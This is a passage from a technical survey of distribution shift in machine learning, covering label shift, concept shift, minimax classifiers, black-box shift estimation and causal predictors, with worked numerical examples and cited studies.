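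Mallinar and colleagues also tested linear models of this kind on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Models trained on the original photographs were more accurate on blurred test images than on unblurred ones, because blurring removes variance. They were less accurate on images with added noise, which increases the weak variances. Neural networks behaved similarly only when the inputs had more dimensions than the training set had examples. When the training examples outnumbered the dimensions, as is usual in practice, the networks performed best on unshifted images, though blur still harmed performance less than noise did.

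Overparameterisation protects mainly against shifts in the weak directions. In Mallinar and colleagues' analysis, R does not affect how much change in the strong directions a model can tolerate. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion and finds that a large shift in the k strongest directions can increase the number of training examples needed from order k to order k³.

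### Simple and complex features

A model can also learn to use some parts of an input more easily than others. *Statistical Learning under Heterogenous Distribution Shift* (Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues, 2023) considers a target that is the sum of two functions, one of a simple feature and one of a complex feature. The complex feature's function comes from a richer set of possible functions, so it takes more data to learn.

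The standard bound on the model's excess squared error on the target is ν × E. Here E is the excess error on the source and ν is the largest density ratio for the two features taken together. Simchowitz and colleagues split the error and obtain

target error ≤ 2(ν × E_s + ν_c × E),

where E_s is the source error in the simple part, apart from any that the complex part makes up for, and ν_c is the largest density ratio for the complex feature alone. Suppose that ν = 100, ν_c = 2, E = 0.01 and E_s = 0.0001. The standard bound is 1, but the new one is 2(0.01 + 0.02) = 0.06. A large shift in the simple feature does little damage because it multiplies a very small error.

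To test the idea on neural networks, Simchowitz and colleagues call a feature simpler if a model that predicts it loses less accuracy between training and test data. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, contains pictures of waterbirds and landbirds against backgrounds of water or land. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023), the longer version of the paper, reports perfect training accuracy for predicting both the background and the type of bird. Test accuracy was 96% for the background and 88% for the type of bird, so the background is the simpler feature. As expected, a bird classifier's accuracy changed less when the share of land backgrounds changed than when the share of waterbirds did.

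This comparison is not entirely fair because the type of bird is also the label. Changing the share of waterbirds therefore changes the class frequencies, which can affect accuracy even if both features are equally simple. An experiment with a simulated robot arm avoids this problem. The arm had to push an object to a goal, and its controller received the object's mass and the damping in the arm's joints as inputs. Mass was the simpler feature, and making it more variable reduced the success rate less than making the damping more variable did.

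The theory assumes that the true relation is additive and that the model can represent it. In practice, many harmful shifts involve simple features that a model wrongly relies on, such as a background that usually appears with a certain bird. The result is a reason to expect a smaller loss from shifts in simple features, other things being equal, but these shifts can still do harm.

### Inputs the source never produced

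As with the cartoons, the covariance formula fails for inputs that were impossible under the source, because their density ratio is infinite. Suppose that 20% of target cases are of a new kind and the other 80% are distributed as in target B. The familiar cases contribute 0.8 × 6.4%, or 5.1 percentage points, to the error. The new cases can contribute anything from 0 to 20 points, so the overall error is between 5.1% and 25.1%. We cannot narrow this range using source data alone.

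Weighting cannot help either, because the source contains no examples of the new kind to weight. Feng and Tian describe an infinite density ratio as "not fixable in general". The exceptions depend on assumptions about the relation between inputs and labels. Suppose a drug trial tests doses of 10, 20 and 30 mg, and doctors later prescribe any dose in between. Almost every later dose has an infinite density ratio, but if the response is linear in the dose, the trial data are enough to predict the response. Simchowitz and colleagues show that, for linear functions, a ratio of variances can replace the density ratio and stays finite in cases like this one. The variance ratio also becomes infinite if every patient in the trial received the same dose, because the data then contain no information about the slope.

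Source data can't confirm an assumption about how the output depends on the input beyond the range the data cover. If all source inputs lie between 0 and 1, the curve y = x² fits them just as well as a curve that follows x² up to 1 and then continues in a straight line with slope 2. At x = 2, the first curve gives 4 and the second gives 3. A model that assumes the parabola scores perfectly on the source data whichever of the two curves is true, but its prediction at x = 2 is correct only if the true curve is the parabola.

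## When a change in class frequencies does no harm

Because label shift leaves the distribution of inputs within each class alone, a fixed classifier labels the same share of each class correctly as before. This share is the class's recall, written R_k for class k. If q_k is the frequency of class k in the target, then

target accuracy = Σ q_k R_k.

Accuracy is an average of the recalls, and a label shift changes only the weights.

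### The change in accuracy

With two classes, let π be the share of positives. Accuracy is πR₊ + (1 − π)R₋, which equals R₋ + π(R₊ − R₋), a straight line in π. If the share of positives goes from π_P in the source to π_Q in the target,

change in accuracy = (π_Q − π_P)(R₊ − R₋).

Error changes by the same amount as accuracy, in the opposite direction. Accuracy rises if the class with the higher recall becomes more common, and stays the same only if the class frequencies have not changed or the two recalls are equal.

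With more than two classes, accuracy stays the same when

Σ (q_k − p_k) R_k = 0,

where p_k is the source frequency. In geometric terms, the vector of frequency changes is orthogonal to the vector of recalls. This can happen even if all the recalls differ. Suppose three classes have recalls of 95%, 85% and 75%. If the middle class loses 20 percentage points of frequency and each of the others gains 10, the gain from the easy class cancels the loss from the hard one.

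The table shows how a classifier with 70% recall on positives and 95% on negatives performs on the source, where positives make up 20% of cases, and on two possible targets. Precision is the share of the cases the classifier flags as positive that really are positive.

| Share of positives | Accuracy | Precision | Accuracy of always answering "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (source) | 90% | 78% | 80% |
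| 5% | 93.75% | 42% | 95% |
| 50% | 82.5% | 93% | 50% |

When positives fall from 20% to 5% of cases, accuracy rises by 0.15 × 0.25, or 3.75 points, but the classifier now does worse than a rule that labels every case negative. Correct alarms fall from 14% of all cases to 3.5%, while false alarms rise from 4% to 4.75%. A flagged case was probably positive in the source but is probably negative in the target, so flagging it is no longer the right decision. The classifier still uses the old decision threshold, which is no longer the best one.

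Drummond and Holte, in *Severe Class Imbalance*, show that if the classes become unequal enough, every imperfect fixed classifier makes more errors than the majority rule, which always names the more common class. For the classifier in the table, this happens when positives fall below 6.7% or rise above 76%. Moving the threshold helps only up to a point. Drummond and Holte calculated the lowest possible error for two classes whose inputs follow overlapping bell curves. When the classes were equally common, the best classifier had 10% error, which was 80% lower than the majority rule's. The reduction fell to half at a ratio of about 10 to 1, and to a quarter at about 50 to 1.

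A classifier that is less accurate than the trivial rule of always answering "negative" can still be useful, because the trivial rule never finds a positive. If a missed positive counts as a loss of 10 and a false alarm as a loss of 1, the classifier's average loss at 5% positives is about 0.20, against 0.50 for the trivial rule.

When class frequencies change, another measure can also move in the opposite direction from accuracy. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), which studies 30 medical image tasks, gives the example of a test with 80% recall on positives and 90% on negatives. When positives drop from half of the cases to a tenth, the correlation between predicted and true labels falls from 0.70 to 0.56, although by the recall formula accuracy rises from 85% to 89%.

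### Correcting the probabilities

If a model outputs probabilities and the new class frequencies are known, a developer can move the threshold without retraining. Written out in full, the rescaling derived earlier is

Q(y | x) = P(y | x)(q_y/p_y) / Σ_k P(k | x)(q_k/p_k).

When positives fall from 20% to 5%, the ratio of new to old frequency is 0.25 for positives and 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, for negatives. The correction lowers a 78% probability of being positive to about 43%. To reach 50% after the correction, a case needs an original probability of about 83%. If positives instead rise to 50%, an original probability of 20% is enough. Choi and Seo (2025) show in *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets* that, for a neural network, the correction amounts to adding the log of this ratio, log(q_y/p_y), to each class's raw score before the network converts the scores to probabilities.

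Accuracy can stay stable when class frequencies change even though the shift has left a classifier less accurate than it could be. In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker trained a small neural network on equal numbers of two artificial classes, then tested it with the share of positives set to 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. Without correction, average accuracy stayed between 87.0% and 90.4%. At 10% positives it was 90.1%, up from 87.0% at equal frequencies. But always answering "negative" would have scored 90%, and correcting the network's outputs with the true frequencies raised its accuracy to 94.0%.

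This helps explain the warning in *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) that overall accuracy will almost always suffer if developers don't correct for the change in class frequencies. Here, "suffer" means that the classifier is less accurate than a corrected one would be on the same target, not less accurate than it was on the source.

The correction works well only if the model's probabilities are accurate. Saerens and colleagues also trained networks on 50 cases of each class from three medical datasets and tested them on data with 20% positives. Correcting with the true frequencies raised accuracy from 67.4% to 78.3% for diabetes, from 68.0% to 79.1% for liver disorders and from 91.3% to 92.6% for breast cancer. Despite their large gains, the diabetes and liver networks still scored below the 80% that always answering "negative" would have achieved. Correct probabilities would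 have done at least as well as that rule, so these networks' probabilities must have been inaccurate in ways beyond the class frequencies.

### Classifiers with equal recalls

If a developer expects the class frequencies to change but can't predict how, they might choose a classifier with the same recall on every class. Its accuracy equals that recall whatever the frequencies are, so label shift can't change it.

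To see how much accuracy this loses, suppose that the classifier in the earlier example gives each case a score, and that the scores for the two classes follow bell curves of equal width. The threshold that gives recalls of 70% and 95% is then almost the best one when 20% of cases are positive. Lowering it until the recalls are equal gives 86.1% on both classes.

| Share of positives | Accuracy with original threshold | Accuracy with best threshold for that share | Accuracy with equal recalls |
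|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93.75% | 96.3% | 86.1% |
| 20% (source) | 90% | 90.1% | 86.1% |
| 50% | 82.5% | 86.1% | 86.1% |

The protection lowers accuracy on the source by about four points. It helps if positives become much more common, but at 5% positives the classifier is about ten points less accurate than it would be with the best threshold, and nine points less accurate than always answering "negative".

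In decision theory, this is a minimax classifier, which minimises the highest error that any class frequencies could produce. Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro (2007), in *Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions*, explain its drawback with a graph. The lowest achievable error, plotted against the share of positives, forms an arch. If a classifier is optimal for one share, its error is a straight line that touches the arch at that share and lies above it elsewhere. The minimax classifier's line is horizontal and touches the top of the arch, so the classifier is optimal only for the least favourable class frequencies.

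Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues consider this approach too pessimistic for some uses. In a marketing campaign, preparing for the worst case could mean assuming that there are no potential customers. They propose minimising the largest regret instead. When performance is measured by error rate and the class frequencies are completely unknown, the two methods give the same classifier, but they can differ when the benefit of a correct decision depends on the class. Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues also show that knowing a range for the frequencies reduces the largest regret. *Discrete Box-Constrained Minimax Classifier for Uncertain and Imbalanced Class Proportions* uses such ranges to make the minimax classifier less pessimistic.

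Another option is to keep several thresholds or models and choose among them later. In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett combine classifiers into a hybrid that performs at least as well as the best of them under any target conditions. However, the user still has to find out what those conditions are before choosing.

On real images, trying to equalize recall across classes raises error by widely varying amounts. Gilet, Guyomard and colleagues, in *Multiclass Minimax Learning for Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the final layer of trained networks with a minimax classifier. For one network on breast ultrasound images, test error rose from 16% to 19%, while the gap between the two classes' recalls shrank from 46 points to zero. That may be a worthwhile trade. On images of seven kinds of skin lesion, error rose from 30% to 54%, and a gap of 37 points between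 recalls remained. Always predicting the most common kind, which made up 67% of the images, would have given only 33% error.

In a third dataset, of retinal scans, the four classes each made up between 8% and 47% of the training and validation images but 25% of the test images. From validation to test, the original network's error rose from 6% to 28% and the minimax version's from 13% to 21%. None of the minimax version's classes had more than 13% error in validation, so a change in frequencies alone could not have pushed its overall error above 13%. Its recalls must have fallen too. Gilet and colleagues fitted the new layer to the validation images, which probably inflated its recalls there.

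Choi and Seo give two reasons why recalls are hard to equalise in practice. A large network can fit its training data perfectly, and its training recall is then 100% for every class, which gives no way to tell which class is weakest. Recall estimates for rare classes are also noisy because they are based on few examples. Choi and Seo therefore set aside part of the training data to look for the class with the lowest recall.

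With equal recalls, accuracy stays stable when class frequencies change, but precision can still fall. In the bell-curve example, precision falls from 61% to 25% when positives fall from 20% to 5% of cases. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports a real detector's precision on three pools of data. It was 100% where all cases were positive, 91% where most were, and 18.3% where 10.5% were. Bayes' rule predicted 17.7% for the last pool. The published figures imply that the detector recognised about two-thirds of the positives and 64% of the negatives in each of the two pools that contained both classes. Its accuracy would therefore have been roughly 67% and 64% in those pools, while its precision fell by 73 points.

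### Estimating the new class frequencies

Correcting the probabilities requires the target's class frequencies, which are usually unknown when the target has no labels. The share of cases that the classifier flags isn't a good estimate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed positives. But if the recalls are known, one can work backwards. For the classifier with recalls of 70% and 95%, the flagged share is

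0.70π + 0.05(1 − π),

so π = (flagged share − 0.05)/0.65. If the classifier flags 8.25% of target cases, the true share of positives is 5%. The recall formula then predicts an accuracy of 93.75% without a single target label.

Lipton and colleagues generalise this calculation to any number of classes and call it black-box shift estimation, because it needs only the classifier's outputs. It has three steps:

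1. On held-out source data, compute the confusion matrix C, whose entry C_ij is the share of cases that belong to class j and receive label i.
2. On unlabelled target data, compute the vector μ, whose entry μ_i is the share of cases that receive label i.
3. Solve Cw = μ for w, the vector of ratios q_k/p_k.

Multiplying each ratio by the source frequency p_k gives the target frequency. Lipton and colleagues use the ratios as weights to retrain the classifier, but a developer can also put them into the correction formula.

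The method assumes that the shift is a pure label shift and that every class in the target also occurs in the source. The classifier need not be accurate or well calibrated, but its confusion matrix must be invertible, so that different class frequencies produce different mixes of predictions. With two classes, the classifier must flag actual positives at a different rate than actual negatives. If it never predicts some rare class, the matrix is not invertible. In that case, Lipton and colleagues suggest using average predicted probabilities in place of hard labels, or merging classes.

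A barely invertible matrix magnifies sampling noise. With 1,000 target cases and exactly known recalls, the estimate of 5% positives has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. If the recalls were 55% and 60%, it would be about 10 points.

The basic idea is much older, and Lipton and colleagues trace it to epidemiology in the 1960s. Saerens and colleagues compared a version of it with an iterative method called EM. EM starts from the source frequencies, corrects every target probability, averages the results to get new frequencies, and repeats until the frequencies settle. When the true share of positives was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% and the confusion-matrix method 18.1%. The confusion-matrix method may have done worse partly because Saerens and colleagues computed the matrix from training data, where recalls tend to be too high. Accuracy after correction was still similar, at 93.6% with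 EM and 93.1% with the confusion-matrix method. Tasche (2017) proves in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* that both methods recover the true frequencies under label shift if they have the full distributions, whereas a third published method, CDE-Iterate, can fail even then.

Lipton and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits and small photographs and found that it gave accurate estimates and improved predictions. They created the shifts by resampling the classes, so the label-shift assumption was guaranteed to hold. The experiments therefore don't show how well the method works when the assumption is only roughly true.

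### When the recalls change

If the assumption is false, the estimate can be far off. For the covariate shift in the first pneumonia table, black-box shift estimation would put the share of patients with pneumonia at (0.50 − 0.05)/0.75, or 60%, instead of the true 42.5%. Lipton and colleagues suggest checking the assumption by reweighting the source inputs by the estimated ratios and seeing whether they match the target inputs. In this example they would match perfectly despite the violation, because the shadow is the only input. With richer inputs, the check can reveal some violations.

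A class's recall can also change when the mix of subclasses within it changes. Suppose half of the positives in the earlier example are severe cases, with 90% recall, and half are mild, with 50%, which gives the overall recall of 70%. If an outbreak raises the share of positives to 50% but 80% of them are mild, recall on positives falls to 58%, and accuracy is 76.5% instead of the 82.5% that the formula gives.

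*On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance* (Webb and Ting, 2005) raises this objection to predicting performance from fixed recalls, and adds that recalls may change when some inputs cause the class. Fawcett and Flach's reply, *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, divides applications into two general types and argues that the objection applies mainly to one of them. Even when the class causes the inputs, the mix of cases within each class has to stay the same for recalls to stay fixed. Pneumonia causes the shadow in both mild and severe cases, for example, but recall can still change if the proportion of severe cases does.

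Some researchers therefore use weaker assumptions. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies shifts whose density ratio is the product of a factor that depends only on the input and a factor that depends only on the label. Covariate shift and label shift are special cases. Under such a shift, the recalls can change along with the class frequencies, so the source recalls and the new frequencies are no longer enough to predict accuracy.

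## When a change in the relation between inputs and labels does no harm

A pure concept shift does not change the distribution of inputs, so a fixed classifier gives each answer as often as before. Its error changes only if those answers match the labels more or less often.

### The signed-change formula

For a binary classifier, let Δ(x) be the change, from source to target, in the probability that input x has a positive label. Where the classifier answers "positive", it errs when the label is negative, so its conditional error changes by −Δ(x). Where it answers "negative", its conditional error changes by +Δ(x). Let s(x) be +1 for a positive answer and −1 for a negative one. Then

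Q(M) − P(M) = −E[s(X) Δ(X)],

where the average is over the inputs, whose distribution is the same in source and target. Accuracy stays the same if the signed changes s(X)Δ(X) average to zero, and rises if the labels move, on average, towards what the model already predicts. With more than two classes, only the probability of the label that the model gives matters. Probability can move among the other labels without affecting accuracy.

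Suppose a model predicts "positive" for half of all cases and "negative" for the other half. The table shows the share of cases in each half whose true label is positive, under a source distribution and four invented target distributions.

| | Positives where the model answers "positive" | Positives where it answers "negative" | Average size of the change | Error | Lowest achievable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
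| Source | 70% | 30% | – | 30% | 30% |
| Target 1 | 90% | 10% | 20 points | 10% | 10% |
| Target 2 | 80% | 40% | 10 points | 30% | 30% |
| Target 3 | 45% | 5% | 25 points | 30% | 25% |
| Target 4 | 40% | 30% | 15 points | 45% | 35% |

In target 1, the labels match the model's answers more often in both halves. In target 2, positive labels become more common everywhere, which improves the model's performance in one half and worsens it by the same amount in the other.

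The model's error on Target 3 is also 30%, because the changes in its error cancel out, but "negative" is now the best answer for both halves and would give 25% error. The lowest achievable error has fallen from 30% to 25%, so the model now has 5 percentage points of regret even though its own error hasn't changed. A developer who watches only the error rate gets no sign that retraining would help.

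Target 4 is the only harmful one, although its labels changed less on average than those in targets 1 and 3. If the model reports probabilities of 70% and 30%, those probabilities are wrong on all four targets, including the one where its error falls to 10%.

### Less noisy labels

Labels often contain mistakes of their own. If clerks enter the wrong label with probability ε, whatever the case, a classifier whose error against the true labels is e has a measured error of

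ε(1 − e) + (1 − ε)e.

With a true error rate e of 5%, the classifier's measured error is 23% when clerks mislabel a fifth of the cases and 9.5% when they mislabel a twentieth. The classifier makes as many real mistakes as before, but fewer of its correct answers are counted as wrong because the records are more accurate. The drop in measured error would be a real gain only if the outcome itself had become more predictable.

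Cleaner labels can also raise measured error if the old mistakes were systematic. Suppose the source labels record mild pneumonia as "healthy", and the model has learned to do the same. When a better laboratory test corrects those labels, the model's "healthy" predictions for these patients start to count as errors.

### Changes in variables the model ignores

If a model uses only part of the input, Z, its error depends only on the joint distribution of Z and the label Y. A shift that doesn't change this joint distribution can't change the error, however much it changes the probability of a label given the full input.

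Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, study a small example with a numerical outcome:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise

X = C₁ − C₂ + noise

C₁ and C₂ both cause Y, but C₁ is not one of the model's inputs. X has no effect on Y, but it carries information about C₁, which makes it a proxy for C₁. The causes and noise terms are all independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The table gives the mean squared error of two linear models whose coefficients are exact for unshifted data.

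| | Model using C₂ only | Model using C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 2 | 1.5 |
| Extra noise in X, with variance 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Mean of C₁ rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |

Extra noise in X changes the relation between Y and the two observed variables, which is a concept shift, but the model that ignores X is unaffected. However, that model does worse than the one that uses X when there is no shift, and much worse when C₁ changes, because X would have revealed part of the change. Ignoring X improves performance only when the extra noise has a variance above 2. Zuo and Wang found the same pattern in simulations that fitted both models to data pooled from many shifted environments.

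### Stronger spurious correlations

A spurious correlation is an association between a feature and the label that helps prediction in the source but need not hold elsewhere. A model that relies on such a correlation improves if the correlation grows stronger, though people usually discuss the case where it weakens or reverses.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a set of images that combine photographs of birds with separate photographs of backgrounds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, according to *Just Train Twice* (2021). Suppose a rule labels every bird on water a waterbird and every bird on land a landbird. Applied to equal numbers of both kinds of bird, it has 5% error when 95% of backgrounds match. Its error falls to 1% if the share of matches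 rises to 99%, and rises to 50% if the share falls to half.

Neural networks use both the bird and the background. If a network's accuracy is a on matching pictures and b on the others, and a share m of the pictures match, its overall accuracy is

m a + (1 − m) b.

Sagawa and colleagues' standard network had 97.3% accuracy on average but only 60.0% in its worst group, where a group is a combination of bird and background. If the background matched the bird in 95% of pictures, accuracies of 99% on those pictures and 65% on the others would produce the same average. With those two accuracies, the average would rise to 98.7% if 99% of backgrounds matched, but fall to 82% if half did and to 67% if 5% did.

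The reported average accuracy depends on how the groups are weighted. The Waterbirds test set shows each kind of bird equally often on both backgrounds, but *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) describes weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training data. This average estimates accuracy on a target distribution where bird and background are as strongly correlated as in training.

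Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks to minimise the loss in the worst group instead of the average loss. With a strong penalty on large weights, this raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6% and lowered average accuracy slightly, to 96.6%. The standard network is therefore better if the correlation stays the same or strengthens, but worse if the correlation weakens enough.

Whether this counts as concept shift depends on what the model receives as input. It does if the model receives only the background, because the probability of "waterbird" given water has changed. If the model receives the whole picture and the bird is clearly visible, the bird determines the label, so only the mix of pictures has changed, which is covariate shift. Pictures with blurred birds fall in between, because the background then provides evidence about the species.

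A model can score well on the target data while still relying on a spurious correlation. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that, on clinical data with artificially strong correlations, models from ordinary training did worse than chance where the correlation reversed. A comparison model did exceptionally well there, but only because it relied completely on the reversed correlation.

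### Predictors built on stable mechanisms

A developer who does not know which way a correlation will move can try to avoid depending on it. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) discusses a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia using records of hospital patients. It learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death because the hospital tended to send patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The model was intended for deciding whom to admit, and its predictions for these patients would have been dangerously wrong for that purpose.

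Subbaswamy and colleagues draw such a problem as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. The developer marks each arrow that may change, such as the one from asthma to intensive care. A predictor is shift-stable if the conditional distribution it models stays the same however the marked arrows change. If the records had shown who received intensive care, the probability of death given pneumonia, asthma and intensive care would have stayed the same when admission policy changed.

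The simplest way to make a predictor stable is to leave out inputs, but this can discard a lot of useful information. For example, suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and from stylistic features such as text and colouring, which vary between hospital departments. To make this model stable by leaving out inputs, the developer must leave out both the X-ray and the stylistic features, so every patient gets the same probability.

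Two finer methods keep more information. One calculates what would happen if somebody set a variable from outside, which removes every arrow into that variable in the causal graph. The other removes a single arrow, for instance by subtracting one variable's effect from another variable. But the data aren't always enough to calculate these quantities, and removing a single arrow also requires assumptions about the form of the relations.

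A predictor's error can change even when the conditional distribution of the label given the inputs it uses is stable. This stability removes concept shift for those inputs, but their distribution can still change, and some inputs may be harder to predict from than others. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the mean squared error is constant for linear models in which all variables have mean zero and are jointly Gaussian. In these models, the outcome's variance around its predicted value is the same at every input, so covariate shift cannot change the average error.

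The protection covers only the shifts that the developer marked, and it reduces accuracy when those shifts are small. Subbaswamy and colleagues tested this on hourly bike rental data, using each season in turn as the source and the other three as targets. The unstable model used all the weather measurements, and the stable one used only humidity and wind speed.

| Mean squared error | All measurements | Humidity and wind speed only |
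|---|---|---|
| Source season (median) | 37 | 41 |
| Target seasons (average) | 51 | 58 |
| Target seasons (range from lowest to highest) | 105 | 35 |

The stable model varied much less, but it was worse on average even in the target seasons. An algorithm had also chosen its two inputs using data from all four seasons, an advantage that a developer facing an unknown target would lack. Its error still varied by 35, so the linear theory's result of constant error did not fully hold for this non-linear model.

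### Whether causal predictors transfer better

The best-known candidates for stable predictors use only the direct causes of the label. If a shift changes the causes but not the mechanism that turns them into the label, the probability of the label given all its causes stays the same. Under further assumptions, a causal predictor then has the lowest worst-case error over all such shifts, however large. But Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) note in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* that the predictor's error on any particular target is bounded but not necessarily low.

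In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested causal predictors on 16 tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They used published research and expert advice to sort the features. For diabetes, they classed education and former smoking as causal. They called obesity "arguably causal", because diabetes treatment can also lead to weight gain, and high blood pressure "anti-causal", because diabetes raises the risk of it. They trained many kinds of models on each set of features and tested them in new domains, which for diabetes were different racial groups.

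Models that used all the features had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, in both the original and the new domains in all 16 tasks. They also lost significantly less accuracy between domains than causal models did in seven tasks. Causal models clearly lost less in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, and they did so by predicting the majority label for everyone, which can keep accuracy stable because it ignores the inputs.

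Adding anti-causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks that had them. Training methods designed to find causal or invariant relations did no better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features. These results held when Nastl and Hardt moved single features between the sets, with one exception. In a task about whether students answer questions correctly, removing the skill that a question tests improved accuracy in the new domain, even though that skill is almost certainly a cause.

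The comparison is partly between models with few features and models with many. For hospital deaths, Nastl and Hardt classed only five of 7,491 features as causal, and in seven of the 16 tasks the causal models did little more than predict the majority label. They conclude that the theory's assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind, but they don't claim to refute the theory itself. They also conclude that advocates of causal methods should produce real datasets where the methods work.

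Several later papers offer explanations. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) examined three of the datasets with the largest gaps between the two kinds of model in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. Many of the features classed as causal, such as place of birth and race in the income data, had the largest concept shifts, whereas many non-causal features had almost none. Machlanski and colleagues infer that either the classification was wrong or unobserved variables interfered. This helps explain the result but does less to defend the method, because developers would face the same difficulties when choosing causal features.

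Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a case where the expected advantage appears. In their equation,

y = a x + s (b · r) + noise,

x is the causal feature, r is a list of non-causal features, and s is 1 in training. The model with all the features won when s stayed at 1, and the causal model won when s became −1. The equation also shows how large a change the causal model needs before it wins. Suppose that r is independent of x, that b · r has mean 0 and variance v, and that the noise has variance 1. After training on plenty of data, the mean squared errors are

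- 1 + (1 − s)² v with all the features
- 1 + s² v with x only.

The two models' errors are equal at s = 1/2, so the causal model has the lower error only if the relation between r and y loses more than half its strength or reverses. With v = 1, a full reversal raises the all-features model's error from 1 to 5, while the causal model's error stays at 2. But r helps to generate y in this equation just as x does, so the simulation shows the value of relying on stable features, not specifically on causes.

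In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) attribute Nastl and Hardt's result to hidden confounders, unobserved variables that affect both the inputs and the label. If a confounder's distribution changes, the probability of the label given the observed causes can change too, even though every mechanism stays the same. In their simulated data, the outcome rises with the input within each environment but falls with it in the pooled data, so a model trained on the pooled data learns a relation with the wrong sign. Adding a variable that carries information about the confounder improves predictions in new environments, whether or not that variable is a cause. Zuo and Wang's example is similar, except that their unobserved cause does not affect the observed one.

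The choice of benchmark may also favour models that use all the features. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular test sets contain no shift that makes spurious correlations harmful. On these sets, models that are more accurate on source data also tend to be more accurate on target data, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* describes a method that searches the target data for subsets where the pattern does not hold. Its results show that such subsets exist, but not that a deployed model would encounter data resembling them.

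Some direct evidence supports causal methods. *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2024) reports that its causal method was more accurate than competing methods, both on average and in the worst domain, on real and partly synthetic data. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports a more typical pattern, in which a causal method was competitive on average and better than its rivals only in the worst domain. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) reports that a model trained on patients aged up to 75, with only direct causes as inputs, predicted well for older patients. But the paper acknowledges that non-causal variables can improve accuracy, and includes a version of the model that uses them.

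On this evidence, using all the features is the better default for tabular data, unless we have a specific reason to expect an important correlation to weaken sharply or reverse. The admission policy in the pneumonia example is such a reason, and Nastl and Hardt name that task as one where causal methods may help. They also suggest that ordinary training often works because, if the domains are reweightings of one another, the best classifier in one is the best in all. This is true if the weights depend only on the inputs, but label shift is also a reweighting, and it can change the best decision.

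Zuo and Wang's method uses unlabelled target inputs, rather than a fixed rule, to determine whether to use a proxy. Extra noise in the proxy shows up as higher variance in those inputs. The method beat fixed choices in simulations and two applications, though only slightly on census income data. Zuo and Wang also prove that the method can't always work, because a change in an unobserved cause and a change in its proxy can affect the inputs in the same way but require opposite decisions about using the proxy.

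Kostin and colleagues consider developers who have a few labelled target cases and several candidate sets of stable features. In their skin-cancer example, one candidate set contains the causes of the disease, and another also includes a symptom that may or may not have shifted. For linear regression, they show that the number of labelled target cases needed to reliably pick the better candidate grows in proportion to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the candidates' target errors. Large shifts tend to make Δ large, so causal knowledge is most useful when the target is very different from the source.

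### Concept shift without overlapping inputs

The signed-change formula assumes that source and target have the same inputs. If some target inputs never occur in the source, the source does not determine their label probabilities, so the size of a concept shift is undefined.

Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier's source data consists only of photographs, and its target data is 80% photographs and 20% cartoons. The photographs are labeled as before, and every cartoon shows a cat. Because the source contains no cartoons, we can assign any value to its probability of "cat" given a cartoon. If we choose 1, the probability of "cat" given an image doesn't change between source and target. If we choose 0, it changes by an average of 20 percentage points across the target images.

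One remedy is to compare labels only on inputs that both distributions share. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* instead proposes a definition that compares each target input with source inputs near it. The definition has three steps:

1. Match the source inputs with the target inputs so that matched inputs are close together on average. A penalty with strength β spreads each input's matches over several partners.
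2. For each matched pair, measure the distance between the source's label probabilities at the source input and the target's label probabilities at the target input. For a yes-or-no label, this is the difference between the two probabilities of "yes".
3. Average these distances over all the matched pairs.

Every comparison now involves inputs that occur in their own distribution, so the result never depends on an arbitrary value. If β is above zero, there is only one best matching, so the measure has a single value. If β is zero and the two input distributions are identical, each input is matched with itself, and the measure equals the older definition when the input fully determines the label. But these two properties require different settings of β. With β above zero, the measure can be positive even when source and target are identical, because it compares each input with its neighbours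 as well as with itself.

The new measure can also indicate a concept shift when the same rule holds for all inputs. Suppose the probability of a positive label is x/2 for every x from 0 to 2, with source inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and target inputs between 1 and 2. Matched inputs are 1 apart on average under any matching, so the measure gives a concept shift of 0.5. On the usual view, this is a pure covariate shift. The source data are consistent with both this case and one where the rule changes at x = 1, so any measure that avoids assumptions about unseen inputs must treat the two alike.

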